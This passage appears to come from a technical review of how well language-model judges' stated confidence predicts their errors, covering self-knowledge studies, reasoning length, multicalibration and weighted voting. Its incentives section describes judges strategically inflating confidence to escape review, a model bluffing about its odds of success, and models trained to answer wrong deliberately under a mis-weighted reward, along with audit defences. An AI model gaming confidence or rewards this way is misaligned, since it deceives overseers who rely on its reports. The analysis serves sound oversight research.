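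The shared estimate worked best on extreme questions. On SQuAD, questions' positions on the shared confidence factor had a correlation of 0.59 with their positions on a matching factor for correct answers. The correlation fell to 0.23 when extreme questions were excluded, leaving those where 10% to 90% of the models answered yes and 10% to 90% answered correctly. Users most need help deciding which answers to check on these remaining questions.

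Moran and Whiting suggest that the shared estimate on SQuAD follows surface cues such as length and vocabulary, but those cues don't seem to be the whole explanation. The 19 text features were close to chance on SQuAD while the models' replies reached 0.62 and 0.73, so asking for confidence must provide information that these features don't.

Privileged self-knowledge would be information about a model's own errors that an outsider could not get from the question or from other models. Moran and Whiting looked for it in pairs of models where one said yes to a question and the other said no, and checked whether the one that said yes did better. The rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance averaged 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among pairs with similar overall accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every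 benchmark except MATH.

The exception on MATH came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it, so their replies reflected an attempt. Judges usually report confidence after working out a verdict, so results for confidence stated before any attempt may be a poor guide to how informative judges' confidence is.

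Xiao, Patil and colleagues also found, in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026), that models had no advantage in predicting their own correctness. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2%. This is weak evidence, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done about as well. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better at predicting both models' errors. Qwen was the stronger model on these questions, and the ability to judge whether an answer was right apparently mattered more than having written it.

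Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such tests can miss privileged knowledge. Models of similar size succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so information about one model's success also predicts another's. The researchers trained probes to predict the errors of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using each model's own hidden states and those of the other two. On full test sets, a model's own hidden states generally predicted its errors no better than the other models' hidden states did.

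They then tested the same probes only on questions that one of the two models got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, a model's own hidden states gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%, but they gave no advantage in mathematics. Predictions from every source were also much less accurate on these questions than on the full test sets, so the advantage makes only a small difference to a user who reviews a normal mix of items.

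These results are compatible, since a model's hidden states may contain a little private information about its factual errors that its yes-or-no reply leaves out. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found results that fit this explanation. On most of their datasets, hidden states predicted errors much better than stated confidence did. A user who sees only a judge's words can't count on getting this information by asking.

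### The length of the reasoning

Reasoning length is a trace feature that can be measured without labels or an extra question to the model. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) compared it with stated confidence in six reasoning models, all built on Qwen2.5, across ten datasets and three ways of asking for confidence. Shorter reasoning counted as higher confidence. On average, the AUROC for length was within 0.02–0.03 of the AUROC for stated confidence. For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC for length averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.81 across the datasets.

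Neither reasoning length nor stated confidence used labels, so neither had that advantage. The researchers also combined the two without labels, by rescaling both to have the same mean and spread within each dataset and then adding them, with shorter reasoning counting in favour of the answer. For the four larger models, the sum did better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Among answers with the same stated confidence, length still helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

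Length could predict errors only because harder questions need more reasoning. Devic and colleagues tested this on 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty. Within each difficulty level, both length and stated confidence still predicted errors better than chance. *ShorterBetter* (2025) controlled for difficulty more directly by having two small models answer each of 150 problems ten times. On problems with both right and wrong attempts, the wrong ones averaged over 5,000 tokens longer. Length thus differs between attempts at the same problem, unlike any feature of the question.

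The model's choice of words seems to be part of the explanation. Devic and colleagues identified tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait", that tend to appear where the model could easily have continued differently. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting the 50 strongest of these tokens predicted errors about as well as length did (an average AUROC of 0.74 against 0.73). Counting a single word per dataset, often "maybe", gave 0.72, but the researchers chose that word using the test labels.

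Training can change how well stated confidence and output length predict error. Devic and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to solve mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The average AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.62 to 0.56, while that of length rose from 0.56 to 0.59. They concluded that reasoning training makes length informative. Althoubi disputes this. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the average AUROC of output length was 0.872 for models with reasoning training and 0.878 for models without it. Althoubi had preregistered the opposite prediction.

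Althoubi also found that length transferred worst of all the signals. When the rule came from a different benchmark, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in all eight models. The relation between length and error can also reverse. *U-Space* found that wrong answers had longer reasoning on all four of its benchmarks, with a median length 1.3 to 4.8 times that of right answers. But in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models did slightly better when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5's average score rose from 0.50 in the quarter of cases with the shortest reasoning to 0.58 in the quarter with the longest.

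Anyone applying this to a judge therefore has to check the direction on labelled verdicts. *SELFDOUBT* describes both stated confidence and reasoning length as inconsistent across models and proposes comparing the amount of hedging in the reasoning with the amount of explicit checking.

### Correcting scores by topic, by reasoning and by both

In October 2026, Fedorova and colleagues used the multicalibration algorithm described earlier to compare an input feature with trace features. Qwen3-8B answered questions from four benchmarks. As in the study by Detommaso and colleagues, the starting score was the probability the model assigned to the token "True" when judging its own answer, so their comparison doesn't test stated confidence directly.

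The topic groups came from clustering the questions by meaning, which gave 27 to 42 overlapping groups per benchmark. For the trace groups, another model, Gemma4-31B, read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, treated several answers as plausible, corrected an earlier claim or checked a key step. It marked explicit uncertainty in 7,723 of the 14,609 test cases and an independent check in 2,414.

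The table gives the Brier scores on new questions. The first row is the score from predicting the benchmark's overall accuracy, p, for every answer, calculated as p(1 − p). "Ordinary recalibration" corrects the starting score without using groups.

| Score | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Starting score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
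| Ordinary recalibration | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Corrected by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Corrected by trace features | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Corrected by both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the model's own score barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After recalibration, it improved the Brier score by only about 0.002 over a constant prediction. Adding topic improved the Brier score by a further 0.010 on MMLU and 0.021 on MMLU-Pro. The two contributions were similar on TriviaQA, and topic contributed nearly twice as much on PopQA. If the model's score and topic overlap, these comparisons may understate the contribution of one of them, because the shared improvement is attributed according to the order of the corrections.

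Trace features predicted error better than topic on every benchmark except PopQA. Adding trace features to topic lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% (PopQA) and 15.0% (MMLU-Pro). Adding topic to trace features lowered it by less than 0.003, except on PopQA, where it fell by 0.016.

PopQA probably differs because the model's accuracy there varied so much by topic. After ordinary recalibration, the average squared calibration error in its worst topic was 0.436, equivalent to an error of about 66 percentage points, compared with about 25 to 36 points in the worst topic on each of the other three benchmarks. Topic is thus most useful when a model is reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others. For example, a lecturer might use a judge that handles biology well but not organic chemistry.

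Grouping by topic can hide large differences in accuracy, as in the earlier computer-security example. Even after correction by topic, answers scored between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated (76.1% confidence, 74.7% accuracy), but accuracy was 50.0% in one subgroup and 90.6% in the other. The percentages imply subgroups of 34 and 53 answers, and a 41-point gap between groups of that size is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the researchers chose this example from a very large number of combinations, so the Brier scores are better evidence.

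Fedorova and colleagues also prove a condition that an added group has to meet before it can lower the Brier score. At least one of these must hold:

- At some step of the algorithm, correcting part of the new group would improve the score more than any correction available from the existing groups.
- After the algorithm has finished with the existing groups, the score is still outside the permitted calibration error in the new group.

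If neither holds, adding the group does not change which corrections the algorithm makes, their order, or when it stops. The proof assumes that the algorithm chooses existing groups when corrections tie. In the computer-security example, the gap is 1.4 points for all 87 answers but 25.6 points for the 34 whose reasoning treated several answers as plausible. Because the improvement grows with the square of the gap, correcting the 34 would lower the Brier score about 130 times as much as correcting all 87.

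An extra group can meet the condition and still do harm, as the earlier example showed. A new group also doesn't help if the errors within it cancel out. A trace group covers every topic, so correcting it works best when the errors run in the same direction across topics. In six MMLU topics that Fedorova and colleagues plotted, ordinary recalibration left high scores too high for answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty explicitly and too low for the others.

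Trace labels can be expensive or imperfect. When the small model Qwen3-4B assigned them instead of Gemma4-31B, trace features alone did no better than topic on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and only slightly better on TriviaQA. Their advantage over topic therefore depends on a capable labeller. Adding Qwen3-4B's trace features to topic still improved the scores on all four benchmarks.

Another version replaced the labelling model with measures of the length of the reasoning and the frequency of hedging, contrast and tentative phrases, such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". Adding these features to topic gave about 60% of the improvement that Gemma's labels gave on three benchmarks, and about 20% on PopQA.

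Trace features also made the corrections transfer better between benchmarks. In all twelve transfers, correcting by both topic and trace features beat correcting by topic alone. In eleven of them, trace features alone did better still, probably because a topic cluster from one benchmark may not match anything in another. But the improved scores could still be poor. In the transfer from MMLU to PopQA, where correction by topic had raised the Brier score to 0.468, trace features lowered it to 0.245, but giving every answer PopQA's overall accuracy would have scored better, at 0.166.

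### Labels on one side only

In many of these comparisons, the feature predictor learned from labels but the self-report did not. How unfair this is depends on the measure. Recalibration that keeps the order of the scores can't change the AUROC, so the AUROCs in the study by Moran and Whiting, unlike an ECE or Brier score, don't penalise self-reports for being too high. The feature predictors still had an advantage, because they learned which questions a particular model gets wrong.

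Xiao and colleagues roughly measured how much correctness labels help in predicting errors. They had Qwen3-8B read other models' answers to MMLU questions and predict whether each answer was correct. The untrained version stated a probability. The researchers trained other versions on about 10,000 labelled answers from each model and used the probability these versions gave to the token "yes". They also put five similar labelled examples in the prompt, and repeated the untrained tests with the larger Qwen3-32B.

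| Predictor | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B's answers | AUROC, Gemma 3 27B's answers | ECE (Llama, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, stated confidence | 0.805 | 0.738 | 0.160, 0.160 |
| Qwen3-8B, with labelled examples | 0.785 | 0.726 | 0.166, 0.155 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the same model's answers | 0.857 | 0.811 | 0.017, 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' answers | 0.890 | 0.865 | 0.023, 0.029 |
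| Qwen3-32B, stated confidence | 0.833 | 0.725 | 0.161, 0.166 |
| Qwen3-32B, with labelled examples | 0.862 | 0.796 | 0.103, 0.119 |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC by 0.05 to 0.13. Some of this gain may come from replacing stated confidence with a token probability, but the same model read the same answers, so access to better features can't explain the gain. An advantage of 0.05 for a trained feature predictor over an untrained self-report is therefore weak evidence that the features are more informative. Labelled examples in the prompt also helped the larger Qwen model, so labels can be useful without training.

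Labels help most on items similar to the labelled ones. The version of Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' MMLU answers ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (both AUROCs were about 0.90), but its ECE was higher, at 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031. This suggests that it is worth collecting many labels on existing tasks to learn the ranking, and a few on the new task to correct the level of confidence.

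How well a self-report predicts error also depends on what the model is asked to rate. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models rate their answers from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions, including confidence, effort and ability, across 38 tasks. The best dimension, usually effort or ability, had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence on average. Choosing the best of the seven ratings with the same labels used to score them exaggerates this gain. Still, a weak result for stated confidence doesn't show that every kind of self-report predicts error poorly.

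A fairer test would fit three predictors to the same labels, using features, stated confidence or both, and compare them on new items to show what each signal adds. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did this for different self-ratings. On standard tasks, a flexible predictor using all seven ratings had a higher AUROC than a regression on confidence alone, by 0.05 for three proprietary models and 0.11 for nine open-weight models. On hard tasks, the gains were 0.11 and 0.17, respectively. The same design would work for text features.

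Which predictors to compare also depends on how many labels the user has. Someone with no labels can choose between stated confidence, reasoning length and the consensus of several models, but can't train a feature predictor. Someone with 100 labels could measure accuracy in a few strata, but a regression on 19 features would probably fit noise. The feature predictors that did best in these studies used thousands of labels, more than a lecturer marking one course is likely to have.

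### Wrong answers and wrong verdicts

In the study by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's task was close to judging, because it assessed answers that other models had written. But its AUROCs measure how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. A user choosing which verdicts to review needs to know how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, and the two measures can be very different.

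Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. It states 90% confidence in every verdict, so it gives each accepted answer a 90% chance of being right and each rejected answer a 10% chance. A random right answer then gets a higher probability than a random wrong one 64% of the time and ties with it 32% of the time. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC for answers is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. The AUROC for verdicts is 0.5, because every verdict has the same confidence.

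This may help explain why Qwen3-8B's stated confidence reached 0.74–0.81, while judges' ratings of their own verdicts averaged about 0.6 in the automated-grading study. It also limits what the feature results imply for judges, because features that predict a wrong answer don't necessarily predict a wrong verdict. For example, an answer full of hedging may often be wrong, but a judge that rejects it because of the hedging will then be right. Hedging would predict that judge's verdict but not necessarily its errors, and a confident wrong answer might be the one that needs review.

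## Experiments and incentives: how each grouping can be gamed

The judge writes its own confidence and reasoning, so it can distort a grouping by confidence or by features of its reasoning trace. Whoever writes an item decides how long it is and whether it includes a rationale, so they can distort a grouping by item features. Neither controls the topic, which depends on who sets the question.

A judge may overstate its confidence strategically, because it gains something when users trust it, or without any strategy, because its training favoured confident text. The second kind of inflation doesn't depend on what users do with the reported confidence, so a user with labels can correct it by recalibrating. Strategic inflation is harder to correct because the judge may change its reports when the user changes the rule.

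### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a judge believes that its verdict has a probability p of being right, and it reports q. Its Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the verdict is right and q² if it is wrong, so it expects:

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The report affects only the second term, which is smallest when q = p. A scoring rule is called proper if honest reports give the best expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper.

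A judge that estimates a 0.7 chance that its verdict is correct, and reports 0.7, has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it reports 0.9 instead, its expected loss is 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25. Suppose nobody checks verdicts with a reported confidence of at least 0.9, and the judge gains something each time it avoids a check. If that gain is more than 0.04 on the same scale, the judge does better by overstating its confidence. A developer creates this incentive by rewarding a judge in training for sending fewer items to review.

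In general, a gain of b makes overstating worthwhile for every belief less than √b below the threshold. With b = 0.04, a judge with any belief between 70% and 90% does best to report exactly 90%. Suppose its beliefs are accurate and spread evenly between 50% and 100%. If it reports them honestly, a fifth of its verdicts pass the threshold, and 5% of those are wrong. Overstating raises the share that pass to three fifths and the error rate among them to 15%. Recalibration would show the user that verdicts reported at exactly 90% are right about 80% of the time, but it couldn't separate the 70% cases from the 90% ones.

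Giving the Brier score more weight reduces the problem only slowly, since the weight has to quadruple to halve the range of beliefs that the judge overstates. No weight removes it entirely, because a judge whose belief is just below the threshold loses almost nothing on the Brier score by reporting the threshold instead. Economists already knew that guarantees of honesty can fail when a forecaster has a stake in the decision, and *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) traces this result to 2011.

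### A model that gains from being trusted

Arghal and colleagues study a game in which an agent reports high or low confidence that it can do a task. The user then either does the task herself or pays the agent a fee, which it keeps even if it fails. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-round game. If the user thought every high report was honest, she would put failures down to bad luck, so the agent could bluff without penalty.

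They then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and low confidence on fewer than 2% of those it would probably complete. Poor self-knowledge can't explain this, because the model had been told the correct odds.

In a second experiment, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. The table compares the confidence it stated when asked directly with the confidence it stated in the game.

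| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence on right answers minus confidence on wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence is at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The second row matters most to a user because it shows a loss of information, not just a shift in level. The researchers calculate that the model's reports in the first experiment eliminated 68% of what a user could have gained from an honest agent, and that 71% of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model bluffs.

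The study tested one model, and the prompt explained what the model would gain from being trusted, which a judge's prompt normally doesn't do. On the other hand, bluffing in the game can damage the agent's reputation, because a user who delegates a task sees whether it succeeds. Judges often don't face this penalty, because a user who accepts only high-confidence verdicts never checks the ones the judge has overstated.

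### Inflation without a strategy

Small, incidental changes can move a verdict across a confidence threshold. Meyer and colleagues found that rewording the confidence question did this to 4–9% of answers. Training can have a larger effect, and it shifts confidence in one direction.

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two models before and after this training. The models spread their confidence ratings across the scale before training and gave mostly high ratings afterward.

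The researchers traced this to the reward models. They added a line with a random confidence rating to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 out of 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher rating, whether the answer was good or bad. A language model trained against such a reward model learns to state high confidence without learning to match it to the chance that its answer is correct.

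The effect on calibration depended on whether the training prompts asked for confidence. The paper gives results for Llama 3 8B on six datasets with two prompt styles. Ordinary preference training lowered the ECE in 9 of the 12 comparisons, partly because accuracy often rose. Training raised the ECE in 9 of the 12 when some of the prompts also asked for a confidence rating and the reward model scored that rating along with the answer.

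One tested fix removes the confidence rating before the reward model scores the answer, then raises the reward if high confidence accompanied an above-average answer and lowers it if high confidence accompanied a below-average one. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, this lowered the ECE from 0.208 before training to 0.046 when the model answered directly. But the AUROC stayed between 0.58 and 0.59, so the fix corrected the level of the model's confidence without making that confidence a better guide to which answers were wrong.

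Rewarding only correct answers can also inflate confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training with such rewards raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and nearly eliminated its variation. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one small model in several ways on the same data. Training it to imitate correct examples gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and a form of preference training made calibration worse.

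These effects also apply to token probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured confidence from token probabilities and found that preference tuning and reinforcement learning multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7. Stated confidence may be affected less. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that it was often better calibrated than token probabilities in preference-trained models.

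### Training with a calibration reward

A developer can also put a proper scoring rule into the training reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B one point for a right answer and subtracted the Brier loss of its stated confidence. They trained it on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six datasets it had not trained on.

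| Training reward | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other datasets: ECE | Six other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The two trained models were about equally accurate on HotpotQA (63.0% and 62.1%). The one trained only for correctness had an ECE equal to its error rate on both sets of questions and an AUROC of 0.50, as it would if it claimed near-certainty every time. The calibration reward therefore lowered the model's stated confidence and also made it informative. However, an average error of 21 points on new datasets is still large. Prompting was a poor substitute for the reward. When the correctness-only model was asked to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34.

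The Brier loss can't be the whole reward, because a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for a correct answer removes this incentive. If a model has a chance p of being right and states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is never below the zero it would get for a deliberate error. If the Brier loss counts double, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%. The model then scores higher on hard questions by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence.

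Tan, Lin and colleagues observed this in practice (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, 2026). The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA whose medium and hard questions lack some of the necessary paragraphs.

| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
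| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Double weighting hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another, so the theory predicts the incentive to game the grouping better than how much accuracy will fall.

A judge that must choose between two verdicts has less room for this trick. If one verdict has a chance p of being right, the other has a chance of 1 − p. An honest report gives both the same expected Brier loss, p(1 − p), so choosing the less likely verdict doesn't reduce the loss. A developer could weight the Brier loss heavily enough to offset much of a side benefit, provided that a missing or unreadable verdict gets a lower reward than any valid one.

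Some proper rules also penalize overstatement more than the Brier score does. Tan and colleagues tested one that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. In the threshold example, reporting 0.9 with a belief of 0.7 would lower the expected reward by 0.13, compared with 0.04 under the Brier score. The larger penalty may also reduce accuracy. On one of the four datasets, accuracy on easy questions was 33% with this rule and 53% with a reward for correctness alone.

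The effect of calibration rewards also depends on the confidence levels a model states before training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three untrained models stated less than 50% confidence on fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens only the outputs a model produces, so it rarely teaches a model to use numbers that it almost never states. After Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

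Their evidence on discrimination is mixed. AUROC didn't rise during training, but on the mathematics test sets it averaged 0.82 with the calibration reward, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model. First fine-tuning the model on examples with an equal number at each confidence level reduced the average ECE after reinforcement learning from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics, and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects.

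All of these models were answering questions. Training a judge in the same way requires reference labels for its verdicts, and the judge would learn to predict those labels, including any mistakes in them.

### Components that inflate confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of inflated confidence inside two models with 3 billion parameters. They collected wrong answers that the models had rated highly, swapped in the correct answer, and kept the cases where the swap lowered the model's preference for high numbers. They then traced which internal components accounted for the difference.

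Removing 3,000 of each network's more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high over low numbers in these cases. The important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across three sets of questions.

Adjusting the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence reduced the ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama-3.2-3B. These gains may overstate the benefit to a user. For Llama, a slightly weaker adjustment gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The stronger adjustment therefore probably improved calibration but reduced resolution, as would happen if the model were moving toward the same low number for every answer.

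### Whether models act on the confidence they state

Stated confidence may have little to do with what a model does if it is just a habit of wording. One way to test this is to let the model decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a penalty of 9 points, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

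*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 points. The models hardly ever declined, even at the highest penalties, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence changed almost nothing. Their stated confidence was still useful, because applying the optimal rule to it improved the scores of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. But the stated confidence was much too high, and the improved scores were still below the zero that a model would get by declining every question.

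Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four answer options, then asked them again with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions they would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

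They also found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity that separated high-confidence from low-confidence cases, and pushed the activity along it. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence.

The prompts may explain much of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues told the models that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. They excluded a fifth model because it declined only 4% of the time, and had to reword a later prompt before Gemma would decline often enough to study. Even GPT-4o followed explicit thresholds poorly. At a threshold of about 46%, it declined half the time when it was 80% confident. So confidence can influence whether a model answers, but models don't reliably apply a stated cutoff or penalty. A user would therefore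 do better to ask a judge for a number and apply the threshold outside the model than to ask the judge which verdicts need review.

The penalties for wrong answers also left the models' stated confidence almost unchanged, whereas the payments in Arghal and colleagues' game, which rewarded being trusted, raised it.

### Changing the item

An item's author can try to change the verdict, or can leave the verdict alone and move the item into a stratum where nobody checks it.

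The experiment by Leng and colleagues is direct evidence of the first kind of manipulation, since a reward model is a type of judge. The added ratings carried no information about the quality of the answers. Yet when the better answer had the low rating and the worse one had the high rating, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without ratings.

Removing hedges may raise a judge's score more than adding confident wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with confident wording 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters were also biased against hedging but not in favour of certainty. A writer scored by such a judge would gain most by deleting "I think", even where the doubt was justified.

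The comparisons in the earlier section on item features suggest how a writer might use padding, rationales and formatting to influence a judge, although most of them are not experiments on manipulation. Bold text might help. Padding could help or hurt, because some judges favour longer answers and others shorter ones. A rationale might persuade a judge even when it is wrong, or count against the answer if the judge spots a mistake in it.

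None of these comparisons measured the second kind of manipulation, which works even if no verdict changes. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of 100 short answers and 70% of 100 long ones, and the lecturer re-marks only the long ones. The long answers are harder to judge because they belong to harder questions. If half of the students with long answers shorten them, the judge's accuracy on short answers falls to 83% (125 of 150). The judge makes the same errors as before, but the lecturer now misses 25 of them instead of 10.

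Students who can try out the judge beforehand can do more damage with fewer changes. Suppose only ten students shorten their answers, and the judge wrongly accepts all ten. The judge is then right on 90 of 110 short answers, or 82%, and each added error benefits the student who caused it. This is also harder to notice than the first kind of gaming, because the share of short answers rises from 50% to only 55%, rather than to 75%.

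Shortening an answer to avoid re-marking fails if length itself causes the judge's errors, because the shorter answer is then easier to judge. Strata based on a cause of error are therefore safer than strata based on a proxy. The two kinds of manipulation can also conflict, since a student who pads an answer to impress the judge moves it into the group that the lecturer re-marks.

### Making gaming harder

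**Features that are hard to fake** are the simplest protection against gaming by authors. A student can't change the topic of a question that the lecturer set, and a fixed word limit leaves little room to vary the length. If a feature has no bearing on quality, the user can remove it before judging, as Leng and colleagues did with the confidence ratings. The user could easily strip out bold text and headings too. These measures don't restrain the judge, which can still write any number without penalty.

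Hiding the strata makes it harder to aim at the trusted group, although authors who submit many items can work out the rule from which ones get reviewed. Hiding the threshold also helps against a strategic judge. Suppose the user draws a new threshold for each verdict, uniformly between 0% and 100%, and the judge still gains 0.04 when a verdict passes. If the judge reports q instead of its true belief p, it now has an expected gain of 0.04 × (q − p) and an expected penalty of (q − p)². It does best by overstating each belief by 2 percentage points, whereas a fixed threshold led it to overstate some beliefs by 20. The user can subtract the 2 points, and the verdicts stay in order except for those with beliefs above 98%, which are all reported as 100%.

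A random threshold has the disadvantage of sending some confident verdicts to review and accepting some doubtful ones. A narrower range wastes less effort but protects less against overstated confidence. If the threshold varies only between 80% and 100%, the judge gains by overstating its confidence by up to 10 points.

Labelling a random sample of verdicts works against gaming by both judges and authors, as long as the sample includes verdicts that would otherwise go unchecked. In the earlier threshold example, overstating confidence raised the error rate among accepted verdicts from 5% to 15%. If the user labels a random sample of 100 accepted verdicts and raises an alarm when at least 10 are wrong, the audit would catch the overstating judge about 94% of the time and wrongly accuse the honest one about 3% of the time.

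If the audit also determines the judge's reward, the penalties on labelled verdicts have to make up for the verdicts that nobody labels. When the user labels one verdict in ten, overstating a belief of 0.7 as 0.9 adds only 0.004 to the judge's average penalty per verdict. Each labelled verdict then has to count ten times as much to restore the penalty the judge would face if every verdict were labelled.

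**Keeping the reliability score out of training** stops a model from learning to raise the score directly. The results for Llama 3 8B illustrate the risk. ECE mostly rose when the reward model scored text that included confidence ratings, and mostly fell when the ratings were left out. Damani and colleagues also put confidence into the reward, but calibration improved. Their reward compared the confidence with the correct answer, while the reward model scored only how the text looked. Developers can therefore train on a confidence score that is checked against labels, but not on the share of verdicts that users accept. They also need to keep some labelled items out of training to check the judge's calibration.

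## Effects on combining the votes of several judges

A user who combines the votes of several judges can weight each vote by the confidence the judge reports or by the judge's measured accuracy on items with the same features. With the first method, overstated confidence can do more harm than with a single judge, because one judge's inflated confidence can outweigh the accurate confidence of the others.

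### How much each vote should count

Suppose an item has two possible verdicts, A and B, which the user considers equally likely beforehand. A judge with accuracy p votes for A with probability p if A is right, and with probability 1 − p if B is right. Its vote for A therefore multiplies the odds of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same factor. If the judges err independently, the factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

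log-odds of A = (total weight of votes for A) − (total weight of votes for B)

weight of a judge = ln(p/(1 − p))

The verdict with the larger total weight is more likely to be right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it for panels of language models. A judge that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its vote for A counts as evidence for B.

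A small error in p changes the weight by about that error divided by p(1 − p). An error of one percentage point changes the weight by about 0.05 when p is 75%, 0.2 when p is 95%, and 1 when p is 99%. The weights are most sensitive at the top of the scale, where overconfident judges put most of their reports. A judge that reports 100% gets an infinite weight and overrules any number of others.

Here is an invented case with three judges and one long item:

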